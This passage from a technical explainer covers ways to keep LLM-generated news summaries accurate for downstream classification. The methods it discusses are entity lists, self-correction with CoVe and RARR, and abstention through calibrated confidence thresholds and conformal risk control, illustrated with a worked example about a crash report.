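Another way to keep a summary accurate is to give the model a list of names to use. In *NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh, 2026), software identified the people, places and organisations in 1,500 news articles, along with other words unusually prominent in each article. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 then wrote summaries guided by those lists. The number of invented entities fell by about 60%.

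This should help most with labels that depend on who was involved or where something happened, such as the country of an event. It helps much less with tone. The summaries were still closer to the political centre and less emotional than the articles, which is why the prompts that preserve moral framing listed loaded words instead of names.

A list of correct names, like a list of correct numbers, doesn't show how its items are related, so the model can still attribute the councillor's criticism to the operator. A list of names would also leave out "died", the word that determines severity in the Port Ellery report, and a search for unusual words might miss it because it is common in news.

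### Self-correction

In self-correction, a model reviews its own summary and rewrites it. Its success depends largely on what the model can see during the review. A model that sees only its summary of the Port Ellery crash, for example, can't discover that it left out a death. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when models revised their answers without new information, it was much like generating another answer from scratch. On subjective tasks, revision also made the answers less varied.

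*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compared three sources of evidence for corrections. For each of 819 news summaries from a collection with planted errors, GPT-4o mini wrote questions about the summary, answered them, and revised it, using two existing methods, CoVe and RARR. The table shows the average probability an entailment model gave that the revised summary contradicted a correct one, and an LLM judge's score for overall quality out of 100.

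| Evidence | Contradiction, CoVe | Contradiction, RARR | Quality, CoVe | Quality, RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 42% | 40% | 50 | 65 |
| Google search excerpts | 34% | 32% | 56 | 67 |
| The original article | 18% | 19% | 70 | 75 |

The original article was clearly the best evidence. Search results helped less consistently. For RARR, the judge's separate score for factual accuracy was slightly higher with the model's memory than with any search engine.

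CoVe often rewrote too much. When a summary wrongly stated that a telescope image would help biologists instead of astronomers, CoVe turned it into a general description of the telescope. Its revision of a summary about a company founder's arrest reported the arrest and then stated that there was no news of one, so a classifier could reach either conclusion. RARR's prompt contained six examples of restrained editing, and its corrections stayed closer to the original summaries. In a small test, 25 people preferred them.

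Even with the source visible, good summaries gain little from another round of revision. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model scored its summaries against the source and rewrote those with low scores. Average scores rose by at most 0.5%. The reported improvements of up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage apply only to summaries that started with low scores. There may have been very few of these, since averages such as 3.67 and 4.33 would fit a group of three summaries.

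The loop also depends on the model noticing what is missing. Nguyen and colleagues tested LLM evaluators on government reports averaging more than 27,000 words, and none gave coverage scores that meaningfully matched human ratings. The evaluators were fairly small models, but summaries of long inquiry reports are also the most likely to leave something out.

### Withholding uncertain labels

A classifier that must choose a category will do so even when the evidence is missing. In the company study, the researchers examined 25 labels that were wrong when the classifier used the LLM's descriptions but right when it used web search results. In four of those cases, the LLM had supplied no usable description, so the classifier's choice was essentially arbitrary. An "insufficient information" label would have been more accurate.

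Models often fail to use this label even when the prompt offers it, as the tests with missing subtopics showed, so builders usually also set a confidence threshold and withhold any label that scores below it. The score may come from the model itself or from agreement between several predictions. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) examined both kinds of score in a system that either routes a support request automatically or leaves it for a person. The threshold can also take costs into account. For example, if a wrong label costs 20 times as much as a human review, it makes sense to withhold any label with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

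A raw confidence score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 5% chance of error, so the builder has to calibrate the threshold on texts that people have labelled. Here are invented results for 400 reports:

| Minimum confidence | Labels accepted | Accepted and wrong | Error rate among accepted | Accepted errors as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 56 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.7 | 340 | 34 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
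| 0.9 | 260 | 13 | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but only 2% of all questions receive a wrong accepted answer. Readers of a published table of labels need the first figure. The second is useful for a cascade, in which a cheap model answers what it can and passes the rest to a better one, because the stages' risks add up to the total risk. A labelling pipeline could work this way by classifying from the summary first and using the full text only for uncertain cases.

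Even a perfect confidence score can't reach a low error rate without withholding something. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum:

share withheld ≥ (current error rate − target error rate) / (1 − target error rate)

The formula assumes the ideal case, in which every withheld label is wrong. To get from 14% to 5% error, a pipeline would have to withhold at least 9.5% of its labels (0.09 / 0.95). The invented pipeline withholds 35% because its confidence scores don't perfectly separate right labels from wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model with an average error of 24% would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its output to reach 10%.

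The error rate on the calibration sample is also uncertain, because with 13 errors in 260 accepted labels, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Choosing the threshold that looks best on the same sample makes the estimate too optimistic, so Sun and colleagues set their thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another. Their method guarantees an average limit on risk, provided that future questions resemble the test questions. That limit can still allow many errors; in their main comparison, it was 45% of all questions.

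A guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels used to establish it. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) showed that, for systems that translate questions into database queries, the reported risk depends on how researchers decide which answers are correct. If reviewers label summaries instead of source texts, as in the Stockholm Environment Institute's test, the threshold can appear to meet its target while omissions go unnoticed.

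Omissions can make the confidence score misleading in the same way. "Four people went to hospital with broken bones" is a clear, complete sentence, and five classifiers that read it would probably all agree on level 2. Comparing labels from summaries by different models, or from the summary and the full text, is more likely to reveal the omission.

Someone has to label the withheld reports from the source text, or the publisher has to state how many there are. Withheld reports are probably long, sparse or ambiguous more often than the rest of the collection, so a count of the accepted labels alone could be biased.

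### Quotations and abstention on the Port Ellery report

Suppose the summariser has to fill in two fields for physical harm, one for injuries and one for deaths, with an exact quotation for each. It may write "not stated" if the report has no evidence. The classifier assigns "insufficient information" if either field is empty or fails the string check. For injuries, the model correctly quotes "Ambulances took all four to hospital with broken bones". The result then depends on the field for deaths:

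| Deaths | Quotation | In the report? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a man of 71, died of his injuries on Thursday night" | Yes | 3 (right) |
| 0 | "There were no deaths" | No | Insufficient information |
| 0 | "Ambulances took all four to hospital with broken bones" | Yes | 2 (wrong) |
| Not stated | None | | Insufficient information |

The string check catches the invented quotation but not the third entry, which quotes real text that doesn't support the value. A second check on whether the quotation supports the value would catch that error. In this case, so would a rule that accepts "0" only with an explicit statement that nobody died.

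However, this rule would withhold many correct labels, because reporters seldom mention that nobody died in a minor accident. A workable compromise is to require evidence about deaths only when the report describes serious injuries, and to send those cases to a classifier that reads the full text.

For the truncated version of the report, "not stated" is the correct entry and "insufficient information" is the correct label. Rereading the stored text would not help, so the pipeline has to download the article again without the length limit.
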